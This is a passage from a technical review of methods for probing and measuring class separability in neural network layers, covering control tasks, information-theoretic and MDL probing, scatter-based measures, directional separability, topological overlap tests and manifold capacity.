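The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least a constant multiple of", and $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the cells in each class. $\omega$ is the largest Gaussian width of the cones. A cone's Gaussian width is how far its unit vectors extend, on average, along a random Gaussian vector, and $\omega^2$ is at most the number of dimensions a cone spans. However, the factors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can grow exponentially with other features of the geometry. The exponent of $\theta_2$ contains $N_-$, so a class made of many separate pieces could still require a very large layer.

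In their experiments, they placed four ellipsoidal cells in an XOR pattern in 1,024 dimensions. With $\omega^2$ held near 0.5, layers of 16 and 24 units separated the classes in at least 95% of trials, whether the cones spanned 32 dimensions or 512. With the span fixed at 128 dimensions, raising $\omega^2$ from 0.05 to 3 increased the widths needed from 8 and 12 to 56 and 256.

Liu and Yang also give a case where random layers of any finite depth and width almost surely fail to make two classes linearly separable. One class is a horizontal strip that runs off to infinity, and the other is a pair of parallel strips above and below it. Far enough along the strips, each ReLU unit is either on across all three or off across all three. The network then acts as a linear map plus a constant, which keeps the middle strip midway between the outer two, so no hyperplane can separate it from both. Two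 ReLU units with chosen weights can separate the classes. Real activations are bounded, so this case matters more for the theory than for probing.

Layers in practical networks are often thousands of units wide, so linear separability alone is poor evidence that training organized a layer. However, the theorems do not explain high probe scores on random networks, because they show only that a separating hyperplane exists for the whole classes, while a probe has to find one from a limited sample. The margin that Dirksen and colleagues guarantee can be extremely small, which generally makes it harder to learn a hyperplane that works on new examples.

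### Control tasks, step by step

Hewitt and Liang were after a different problem, which held-out accuracy misses. Words recur. A probe that can recognize the word "dog" from its vector can memorize that "dog" is a noun and get it right in every new sentence, even if the layer contains nothing about nouns as a category. Their control task measures how much a probe can achieve this way:

1. Start from the real task. Theirs had 45 part-of-speech tags and 39,832 training sentences of news text.
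2. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with the tags' real frequencies as the probabilities.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in training and held-out sentences alike, regardless of context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations, with the same settings.
5. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the *selectivity*.

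Rahul and colleagues used a different test for their speech probes, shuffling the labels example by example. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so the probe should score near chance. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the experiment. When each word gets a fixed random tag instead, a probe can predict the tag for any word it saw in training.

The table gives part-of-speech results for a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Some of the control accuracies are the published accuracy minus the published selectivity.

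| Representation | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained recurrent network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained recurrent network | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

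On the first layer, the MLP gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the control. The MLP could have reached its 97.3% on the real task largely by memorizing words, though the control doesn't prove that it did. Even the linear probe memorizes, scoring 71.2% on control tags that have no connection to grammar.

Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units helped, cutting its control accuracy to 80.6% while it still scored 97.2% on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most common way to restrain probes, but it did not help. At a rate of 0.4, the MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Hewitt and Liang found some signs that the two kinds of probe use different cues. The MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because of the final "s". The linear probe made this mistake much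 less often, but the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns.

Probes on ELMo's first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but their selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes there use it as a shortcut. This is plausible, but the selectivity result doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer's selectivity is higher only because words are harder to recognize there, which lowers control accuracy by 6.0 points. Accuracy on the real task is also 0.6 points lower, so the net gain is 5.4.

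### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restraining the probe. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a property $T$ and a representation $R$. Nobody can compute that quantity directly, but every probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

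$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T|R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T|R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H_q(T|R)$ is the probe's average cross-entropy. Their difference, $H(T) - H_q(T|R)$, underestimates the mutual information between label and representation by the average divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's predictions. A better probe reduces this error, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" are not competing explanations.

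The argument also undermines the goal it starts from, as Pimentel and colleagues point out. If a language model such as BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This would be true whatever BERT had learned, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define *ease of extraction* properly, and mention the usable information of Xu, Zhao and colleagues as a possible attempt.

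They still want a baseline, and propose a *control function* $c$ that removes something from the representation. Theirs replaces each word's vector in context with a fixed vector for that word. The *gain* is the information lost in the exchange:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

In English, a word's part of speech carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Probes left 0.23 bits unexplained with a multilingual version of BERT and 0.39 with fastText's fixed word vectors, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. For the grammatical relation between two words, the English gain was 12.2%, the highest of the 11 languages tested. The part-of-speech gain was negative in six of the 11. A true gain cannot be negative, so in those languages the probes' estimation errors must be larger than the effect. Picking the strongest probe also has a practical drawback, because larger probes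 need more training data (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022).

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because the ideal solver is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for new words. Choosing a probe for high selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, and they see no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language. The practical difference between control tasks and control functions may be small. According to Belinkov, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that the two are almost equivalent as criteria, both in theory and in experiments.

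For comparing layers, the objection mostly confirms that the limit on the probe helps define what is being measured. A perfect probe could not produce the rising curves of the previous section, because the deeper layers of an ordinary image classifier contain no more information about the label than the earlier ones. The complaint about maximizing selectivity is harder to answer, as ELMo's second layer shows.

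### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from representations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the representations predict the labels well, she can send a probe and then only short corrections. The total, called the *description length*, includes the bits used to send the probe, so a more complicated probe lowers the total only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds.

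They compute it in two ways. The *variational code* adds the cost of the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. It treats each weight as a random variable, with a distribution $\beta$ after training and an agreed distribution $\alpha$ beforehand:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\left[\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_i|h_i)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha).$$

The first term is the average code length for each label $y_i$ given its representation $h_i$, with weights $w$ drawn from $\beta$. The second is the code length for the weights, measured by how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. Weights that need little precision have shorter codes.

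The *online code* transmits the labels in blocks, without ever sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, which ends at 0.2% of the data. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks that roughly double in size. The code is short if the probe learns from few examples. The online code needs only an ordinary probe trained on increasing amounts of data, so it is the easier one to adopt.

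Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. Sending the 950,028 training tags without a model would take about 5.2 million bits. The table shows the accuracy on test sentences and the variational code length. The online code gave the same pattern.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Description length, real / control (kilobits) |
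|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and control tasks differ by less than 6 points, but the control task takes more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task's random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative, yet the real tags still take far fewer bits. The random tags depend only on the word, so they suit a layer without context, but the probe has to learn them one word at a time.

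Description length also bears on the dispute over ELMo's layers. The real tags take 85 kilobits at layer 1 and 103 at layer 2, so parts of speech are easier to extract from layer 1, as accuracy also indicates. The ratio of control to real length is slightly higher at layer 2 (5.9 against 5.5), which agrees with selectivity. The first comparison is the relevant one for finding where the property is easiest to read. Voita and Titov report that description length is stable across 10 probe settings, while accuracy is not. Description length still depends on the choice of probe family and, for the variational code, on the distribution $\alpha$.

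### Control accuracy also depends on the layer

Control tasks are based on the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels, and that accuracy on them therefore reflects only the probe. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by comparing the trained network with a fully randomized version. If the assumption held, control accuracy would be about the same on both.

Accuracy on the control task differed between the trained and random networks. A linear probe scored 48.8% with the trained network and 35.8% with the random one, and an MLP probe scored 69.6% and 45.7%. Although the labels are random, each belongs to a particular word, and some representations make words easier to recognize than others. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, the untrained network gave the higher control accuracy, which also supports the conclusion that control accuracy depends on the representation.

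Li and colleagues ran into the problem while testing an alternative to external probes. They added a sequence of trainable vectors to the start of GPT-2's input and trained them until the network itself output the right tag. This method scored 94.3% on parts of speech with the trained network and 13.1% with the random one, barely better than always guessing the most common tag. It seemed to learn the least on its own when judged by the random-network baseline, but it had the worst selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe.

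They trust the random-network result, but that baseline may make their method look better than it is. They suggest that the gap arises because the added vectors work by steering the network's own computation, and noise in a random network interferes with this, though they call for further study. If so, the vectors' failure on a random network doesn't show that they learn little on a trained one. It is safer to conclude that selectivity is a property of the probe and the representation together, so interpreting a difference in selectivity between layers requires checking both accuracies used to calculate it.

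### Position controls in a chain-of-thought study

Control tasks fit word-level properties well, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply them to other properties, such as those of whole sentences. Mehrafarin and Konstas show one way to adapt them in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026). They ran two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. The models first wrote out their reasoning step by step (a chain of thought), and the researchers stored the hidden state at every generated token (a word or piece of a word).

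They then asked each question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced the state at the last position of the prompt with one of the stored states. If the model gave the right answer, they labeled the stored state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". Averaged over tasks, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. They trained one linear probe per task to predict this label from the stored state. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

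Position was an obvious confound, because states from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could estimate how far along the chain a state was and predict the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around this:

- The *origin control* gives all states at the same position one random label. A probe can predict these labels only by working out the position.
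- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer have any connection to individual states.

The origin control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, so position can be partly decoded from the states. The within-position probes averaged 0.55 and 0.53, about what one would get from knowing each position's success rate. The real probes beat them on every task in both models, by averages of 0.28 and 0.26. The gap was smallest for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real probe scored 0.52, near chance.

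States from the same chain are very similar, so the researchers kept all states of a question in the same fold and never tested a probe on a chain used to train it. They also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. The probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairings for each model, though the averages were modest (0.66 and 0.63). The within-position control probes scored 0.52 and 0.51 on this transfer test, close to chance.

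Together these results are good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but they don't rule out other explanations. For example, a probe might respond to the kind of word the model was writing at that point. A control that assigns each word a random label would test for that.

The study also shows that a probe's weights can be a poor guide to how the classes differ, because a classifier may put weight on a dimension only to cancel noise in another. For Llama, the probe's weight vector had a median cosine similarity of just 0.30 with the probe's activation pattern, which nearly matches the difference between the class means. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used the means to build the directions for their interventions in the network. Turning the last state of the direct prompt toward a direction built for that question raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with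 69% for a written chain of thought. However, they used the correct answers to build each direction, and a direction averaged over a task's questions brought no improvement.

### Controls for a sound study

Researchers can design a control task for any property if they can name what recurs between training and test data, such as a word, a position or a speaker, and give each one a random label. But random labels can't expose shortcuts that are real regularities of a dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes that flag harmful requests to language models. One probe on Gemma-3-4b-it scored 98.8% on data like its training set, but 7.5% and 11.9% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. The paper also compares such probes with naive Bayes classifiers that use only short sequences of words. If these classifiers do as well as the probes, the probes may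 be responding to wording.

Belinkov adds that a score needs a reference point at the top as well as the bottom, such as human performance or a model trained directly on the task. Which other controls a study needs depends on what else could explain its result:

| Other explanation for a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe has enough dimensions to fit any labels | Score held-out examples, and report the number of examples and dimensions |
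| One answer is very common | Compare with always guessing it |
| Random features are enough | Probe an untrained copy, and state which weights are random |
| The input already gives the property away | Probe the input layer, or train a simple classifier on word counts |
| The probe memorizes something that recurs | Keep related examples in the same split, and assign random labels to each recurring item |
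| The ranking of layers depends on the probe | Repeat with another probe family, or compare description lengths |
| The probe relies on a quirk of the dataset | Test it on data from another source |

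## Within-class and between-class spread as measures of separation

A probe's score depends on how researchers train it. Scatter measures need no training because they use a fixed formula to compare the spread of points within each class with the spread between classes. However, each formula defines separation differently, so two of them can give completely different results for the same points.

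### Two scatter matrices and two ratios

Take $n$ representations at a layer with $d$ units, sorted into $K$ classes. Class $k$ has $n_k$ members $x_{ki}$ and the class mean $\bar x_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i x_{ki}$, and $\bar x$ is the mean of all $n$ points. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, define the within-class and between-class scatter matrices as

$$SS_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)^\top, \qquad SS_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} n_k(\bar x_k-\bar x)(\bar x_k-\bar x)^\top.$$

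For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top SS_w v$ is the average within-class variance along $v$, and $v^\top SS_b v$ is the variance of the class means along $v$. The two matrices add up to the covariance matrix of all the points.

The simplest way to compare within-class and between-class spread is the trace ratio, $\mathrm{Tr}(SS_w)/\mathrm{Tr}(SS_b)$. It divides the average squared distance from a point to its class mean by the average squared distance from a class mean to the overall mean.

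He and Su use the *separation fuzziness* instead:

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(SS_w SS_b^+) = \sum_j \frac{v_j^\top SS_w v_j}{\lambda_j}.$$

Here $\lambda_j$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $SS_b$ and $v_j$ their eigenvectors. The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and is zero in all others. $SS_b$ usually has no ordinary inverse, because $K$ class means can differ in at most $K-1$ independent directions. $D$ therefore adds up one within-to-between ratio for each direction in which the class means differ. (He and Su's main result, that $D$ shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, comes in a later section.)

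With more than two classes, this sum makes $D$ sensitive to classes that nearly coincide. Suppose three equally large classes have variance 1 in both directions and means at (10, 0), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1). Because the first class is far from the other two, the trace ratio is 0.02, which suggests excellent separation. But $D$ is about 150, because the second and third classes nearly coincide.

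### Two worked examples

For two classes of equal size, $D = \sigma^2/m^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the within-class variance along the line joining the two class means and $m$ is half the distance between them.

Put the means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and give both classes a variance of 1 horizontally and 9 vertically, with no correlation. Then

$$SS_w = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix}, \quad SS_b = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \frac{1}{4} = 0.25, \quad \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(SS_w)}{\mathrm{Tr}(SS_b)} = \frac{10}{4} = 2.5.$$

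The trace ratio is ten times larger than $D$ because it includes the vertical spread, which $D$ excludes because the class means don't differ vertically. Increasing the vertical variance to 900 would raise the trace ratio to 225 and leave $D$ at 0.25. $D$ is the better measure of separation here, since a classifier can use the line $x = 0$ as its boundary and ignore the vertical coordinate. However, a low $D$ does not guarantee linear separability. If the classes are Gaussian, 2.3% of the points lie on the wrong side of that line, and no other line separates the classes perfectly.

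Now put one class on the line $(t, t+1)$ and the other on the parallel line $(t, t-1)$, where $t$ has mean 0 and variance 100. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so

$$SS_w = \begin{pmatrix}100&100\\100&100\end{pmatrix}, \quad SS_b = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad D = 100.$$

The trace ratio is 200. By both measures, the classes are heavily mixed, but the line $y = x$ separates them perfectly, because $y - x$ equals 1 for every point of one class and −1 for every point of the other. $D$ measures spread only along the vertical line joining the means, and the classes overlap almost entirely in that direction. If $t$ is Gaussian, a cut at $y = 0$, halfway between the means, classifies only 54% of the points correctly. Therefore, neither low fuzziness nor linear separability implies the other.

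The four XOR points give an even odder result. At the input, the two class means coincide, so $SS_b$ and its pseudoinverse are zero and $D$ is 0, the best possible score. In the hidden layer, where a line does separate the classes, $D$ rises to 2. Sample means almost never coincide exactly in real data, and classes with nearly equal means get a very large $D$. Still, it is worth checking the size of $SS_b$ when $D$ is low.

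### Invariance, dimension and chance

Shifting all the points, rotating them or multiplying them by one constant changes neither $D$ nor the trace ratio. Other linear transformations can change $D$ substantially, although He and Su remark that they leave it "roughly unchanged". For example, the reversible linear map $(x, y) \to (x, y - x)$ turns the two slanted lines into the horizontal lines $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ and reduces $D$ from 100 to 0. $D$ is exactly invariant to reversible linear maps only if the class means differ in every direction of the space. He and Su's standard networks had 100 units per layer and 10 classes, so the means could differ in at most 9 directions out of 100.

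Fisher's linear discriminant avoids this problem by choosing the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. On the slanted lines, this direction is $y - x$, along which the within-class variance is zero and the ratio is infinite. However, with $n \le d + 1$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, any labeling, even a random one, has a direction that gives an infinite ratio.

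Random labels can also give a low $D$. Suppose $n$ points with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions are split at random into two equal classes. The two sample means differ by chance, and the square of half the distance between them averages $\sigma^2 d/n$. $D$ is then about $n/d$. For 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions that is 0.24, as low as in the first worked example. With $K$ classes the chance level is roughly $(K-1)n/d$, and it is higher if the variance is concentrated in a few directions. He and Su typically used 1,000 images, 10 classes and 100 units, so the chance level was about 90 or more. Dimension alone therefore cannot explain the values near 1 that they report for a trained network's last layer.

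The trace ratio has a chance level of about $(n-K)/(K-1)$ in any dimension, which is 998 for two classes and 1,000 points. Recomputing either measure with shuffled labels is an easy check. So is computing it on test data, where He and Su found a noisier version of their pattern.

### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, compare distances between points instead of variances. Their procedure has three steps:

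1. Shift and rescale each unit's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1/2.
2. Compute the mean distance $\bar\delta_k$ between two points of the same class $k$, and the mean distance $\bar\delta_{kl}$ between a point of class $k$ and a point of class $l$.
3. Average both kinds of distance over the classes, subtract, and divide by $\sqrt d$:

$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bar\delta_k - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\bar\delta_{kl}\right].$$

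Lower values mean better separation, and shuffled labels give a value near 0. Two Gaussian classes centered at (0, 0) and (1, 1) score −0.72 if their variance is 0.04 in each direction and −0.14 if it is 1.

The lowest possible score depends on the number of classes, although Schilling and colleagues describe the score as independent of it. They describe −1 as perfect separation, but the score can reach −1 only with two classes. If $K$ equally large classes have each shrunk to a point, the rescaling in step 1 fixes the average squared distance between them, and the score cannot go below $-\sqrt{K/(2(K-1))}$, which is about −0.75 for ten classes.

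The GDV does not change when a researcher shifts the data, reorders the units or rescales a single unit. Neither $D$ nor the trace ratio is invariant to all three changes. But the GDV depends on the choice of axes. With Gaussian $t$, the slanted parallel lines score about −0.007, almost the same as random labels, and the horizontal lines score −0.45. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets with an average GDV of −0.115 and saw changes of up to about 0.1 in either direction. They also report that copying a coordinate leaves the GDV unchanged, but they tested this on data whose two coordinates separate the classes equally well. Adding units that contain only noise would move the score toward 0.

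In their main experiment, they measured the GDV of test images in fully connected networks with 15 hidden layers. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the GDV fell from the first layer and leveled off near −0.4. On clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), it began to fall after about two layers, and the fall slowed near −0.3. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it stayed flat or rose slightly for about five layers, then fell to about −0.1. They suggest that harder data needs preparatory steps before the classes can move apart. That may be right, but a layer could also make classes more linearly separable without changing the average distances much, as the slanted lines illustrate.

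They also argue that the GDV does not distort the network, unlike a classifier added at a hidden layer, but a probe trained on stored activations doesn't distort it either.

### Scores computed from pairs of points

Averaging distances discards information about how they vary, so Guan, Loew and Ko (2020), in *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers*, compare whole distributions. For each class, they collect the distances between every pair of its points and the distances from its points to those of other classes. They then compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and average it over the classes. The resulting index ranges from 0, for fully mixed classes, to 1.

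The index was 0.23 on a cloud version of XOR with 1,000 points per class, 0.01 on randomly mixed classes, 0.46 on concentric circles and 0.97 on two well-separated blobs. A measure based on Fisher's ratio gave XOR and the circles the worst possible score, because the two class means coincide in each dataset. So the index detects structure that a nonlinear classifier could use, but it doesn't indicate whether a flat boundary is enough. It depends only slightly on sample size. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.0945 with all 50,000 training images and averaged 0.104 with random subsets of 1,000.

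*Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures linear separability directly. For classes $A$ and $B$, it takes every difference $m_{ij} = a_i - b_j$ between a point in $A$ and a point in $B$. The classes are linearly separable exactly when some direction $\omega$ gives $\omega \cdot m_{ij} > 0$ for all pairs. If no direction does, the largest share of these products that any one direction makes positive measures how close the classes are to being linearly separable.

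That share is the highest AUROC a linear score can reach. The best linear accuracy can be lower than this share, although Zhang and colleagues state that it never is. For example, let $A$ be the numbers 2, 4 and 5 and $B$ the numbers 0, 1 and 3. Eight of the nine differences $a - b$, with $a$ from $A$ and $b$ from $B$, are positive, a share of 0.89, but the best threshold labels only five of the six points correctly, an accuracy of 0.83.

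Finding the best direction is computationally infeasible for large datasets, so they replace the count with a ratio of sums:

$$LS_1 = \max_\omega \frac{\left|\sum_{i,j}\omega\cdot m_{ij}\right|}{\sum_{i,j}|\omega\cdot m_{ij}|}.$$

The maximum of $LS_1$ over directions $\omega$ equals 1 exactly when the classes are separable. This maximum is still hard to find, so the experiments set $\omega$ to the difference between the class means, which brings back the weakness of $D$. On the slanted lines with Gaussian $t$, the best direction gives $LS_1 = 1$, while the difference between the means gives about 0.18.

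In their main experiment, they trained eight kinds of network, most of them to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, and computed $LS_1$ for the hidden layers after each of 100 passes through the training data. The scores rose and fluctuated with training accuracy, and layers nearer the output usually scored higher. Because of the shortcut, the scores measure separation along the line between the class means and could miss separability in other directions.

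### Directional separability

In June 2026, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, proposed a score that treats the two classes unequally. Choose a target class $A$ and let $B$ be all competing points. Consider every halfspace (everything on one side of a hyperplane) that contains all of $A$, and find the one with the fewest points of $B$ in it. The score is

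$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H \supseteq A}|B \cap H|.$$

A score of 1 means the classes are linearly separable. If any halfspace containing all 40 points of a target class must also include at least 16 competing points, the score is $1 - 16/40 = 0.6$. The score can change when the classes swap roles. Suppose ten points of $A$ lie in the middle of a line, with five points of $B$ on each side. A halfspace containing all of $A$ must include one of the groups of five, so $s(A,B) = 0.5$. A halfspace containing all of $B$ must include every point of $A$, so $s(B,A) = 0$.

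Wei and colleagues proved that the score stays the same under any linear map that keeps distinct points distinct, even one that adds dimensions. The slanted and horizontal lines therefore both score 1. The measure is well suited to locating where in a layer the separation happens, because when such a map is followed by a nonlinearity, any change in the score must come from the nonlinearity. But the measure is sensitive to outliers, since one stray member of $A$ deep inside $B$ can force the halfspace to include many members of $B$.

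The exact score is hard to compute for large datasets, so it is estimated by searching for good halfspaces and reporting the best one found. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so an estimate of 1 proves that the classes are separable. The experiments used a small vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) trained on Tiny ImageNet, and compared each of the dataset's 200 classes with all the others. Each of the model's 12 feedforward modules expands the representation with a linear map and then applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

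In 20 passes through the data, the search proved 6 classes separable before the first module's GELU and 177 after it. From the third module on, the count was 177 both before and after the GELU. In the untrained network, the first module's GELU raised the average count from 0 to 65, in line with the theorems on random layers. The search could have missed separating hyperplanes that existed before the GELU, so the jump from 6 to 177 may overstate the GELU's effect. For the same reason, the other 23 classes may also be separable.

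### Topological tests of class overlap

All of the measures so far are descriptive. None of them comes with a test of whether a difference between two layers is larger than chance. Majhi supplied such tests in September 2026 for a measure of how much the class clouds overlap. For a pair of classes, the procedure is:

1. Take 200 test examples per class and reduce their representations to five dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
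2. Put a ball of radius $r$ around every point. Find the region that lies inside the balls of both classes.
3. Compute that region's Euler characteristic, which in three dimensions is the number of separate pieces minus the number of tunnels plus the number of enclosed cavities.
4. Let $r$ grow from zero and add up the absolute values.
5. Shuffle the class labels 199 times and repeat. The *interaction quotient* is the real total divided by the average shuffled total.

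A quotient near 1 means that the classes overlap about as much as random groups would, and a quotient near 0 means that they hardly overlap. The rank of the real total among the shuffled totals gives a p-value, which can't be lower than 1/200. A ring-shaped overlap can have an Euler characteristic of 0, the same as no overlap, so the test gives no result if the total stays at zero just after the balls first meet. This did not happen in any of the 52,650 measurements.

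Two classes can be linearly separable even though their thickened clouds overlap, and Majhi uses this to motivate the method. The paper describes the clouds as interpenetrating "at every scale below the margin", but by its own definitions they cannot meet until $r$ reaches half the smallest distance between points of different classes. The slanted lines are $\sqrt 2$ apart, so their balls stay disjoint for radii below 0.71. At larger radii, the balls can overlap along the entire length of the lines, which is many times the gap between them. A linear classifier therefore separates these classes perfectly even though their clouds are entangled at most scales.

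In a 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the mean quotient over all class pairs fell from 0.72 near the input to 0.18 after the last stage, where every pair was significantly separated. The quotient usually agreed with simpler measures. An exception was a vision transformer trained from scratch, where the quotient rose from 0.31 to 0.39 between the sixth block and the final representation, even though the distance between class means kept growing relative to within-class spread.

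The study's most useful lesson for other measures is that a measure's scale can affect the result. Majhi ran 12,375 paired tests to compare training checkpoints of a smaller residual network. The tests first used the raw total, which grows with the size of the activations. Between the untrained network and the first checkpoint, all 1,125 significant changes appeared as increases in overlap, because training was spreading the features out. After Majhi divided the total by the range of radii, 2,026 of the 2,707 significant changes over the whole run were decreases. In the same tests, scatter-type ratios changed significantly at almost every step, in both directions, because any drift of the class means changes them.

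The topological method was no better at ranking which classes are easily confused than a neighbor count that takes much less computation. On MNIST pixels, the quotient had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a simple classifier's confusions, compared with 0.86 for the share of each point's five nearest neighbors that belong to the other class. The topological method has the advantage of describing overlap at each scale and among three or more classes at once. Majhi points out that shuffling labels can also give a p-value for other separability scores.

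### The measures compared

In this table, $n$ is the number of points, $d$ the number of dimensions and $K$ the number of classes.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Dimension | Sample size | Scaling and linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation fuzziness $D$ | Spread along the directions where class means differ | Separating directions at an angle to those | Random labels score about $(K-1)n/d$ | Small samples lower it | Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling have no effect |
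| Trace ratio | Total spread relative to distance between means | Direction of the spread; two close classes among distant ones | Noise dimensions raise it | Small samples lower it | Same as $D$ |
| GDV | Gap between average distances within and between classes | Narrow gaps between elongated classes | Noise dimensions move it toward 0 | Little effect on average | Rescaling single units has no effect; rotations change it |
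| Distance-distribution index | Nonlinear structure such as rings and XOR | Whether a flat boundary is enough | Noise dimensions lower it | Small samples raise it slightly | Same as $D$ |
| $LS_1$ from pairwise differences | Linear separability, if computed exactly | With the shortcut, the same directions as $D$ | Exact score is 1 for any labels if $n \le d+1$ | Small samples raise it | Exact score: reversible linear maps have no effect; shortcut: same as $D$ |
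| Directional separability | Competitors that no halfspace around the target class can exclude | Width of the gap between classes | 1 for any labels if $n \le d+1$ | Depends on the sizes of both classes | Reversible linear maps have no effect |
| Interaction quotient | Overlap relative to shuffled labels | Structure outside the projection; some ring-shaped overlaps | Practical only up to about 6 dimensions | Pair rankings fairly stable from 50 to 400 points per class | Same as $D$ |

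## Manifold capacity: how many classes a layer can separate per dimension

Manifold capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension that a hyperplane can typically split into two arbitrary groups. It therefore covers many labelings at once, while the scores in the previous section describe how well a layer separates one given labeling. The theory comes from statistical physics. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) covers classes shaped like balls, and Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky extended the theory to classes of any shape in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017).

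### From points to whole classes

Each class represented in a layer with $N$ units can be assigned to one of two groups, so that, for example, all cat points go into the first group and all dog points into the second. With $P$ classes, there are $2^P$ such splits. When $P$ and $N$ are large, a hyperplane can separate the two groups in almost every split if $P/N$ is below a critical value, and in almost none if it is above. This critical value is the manifold capacity $\alpha$.

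If every class is a single point, Cover's theorem applies and the capacity is 2, so a layer of 1,000 units can separate about 2,000 classes. The capacity is lower when classes spread beyond a point, because the hyperplane must keep every point of a class on the same side.

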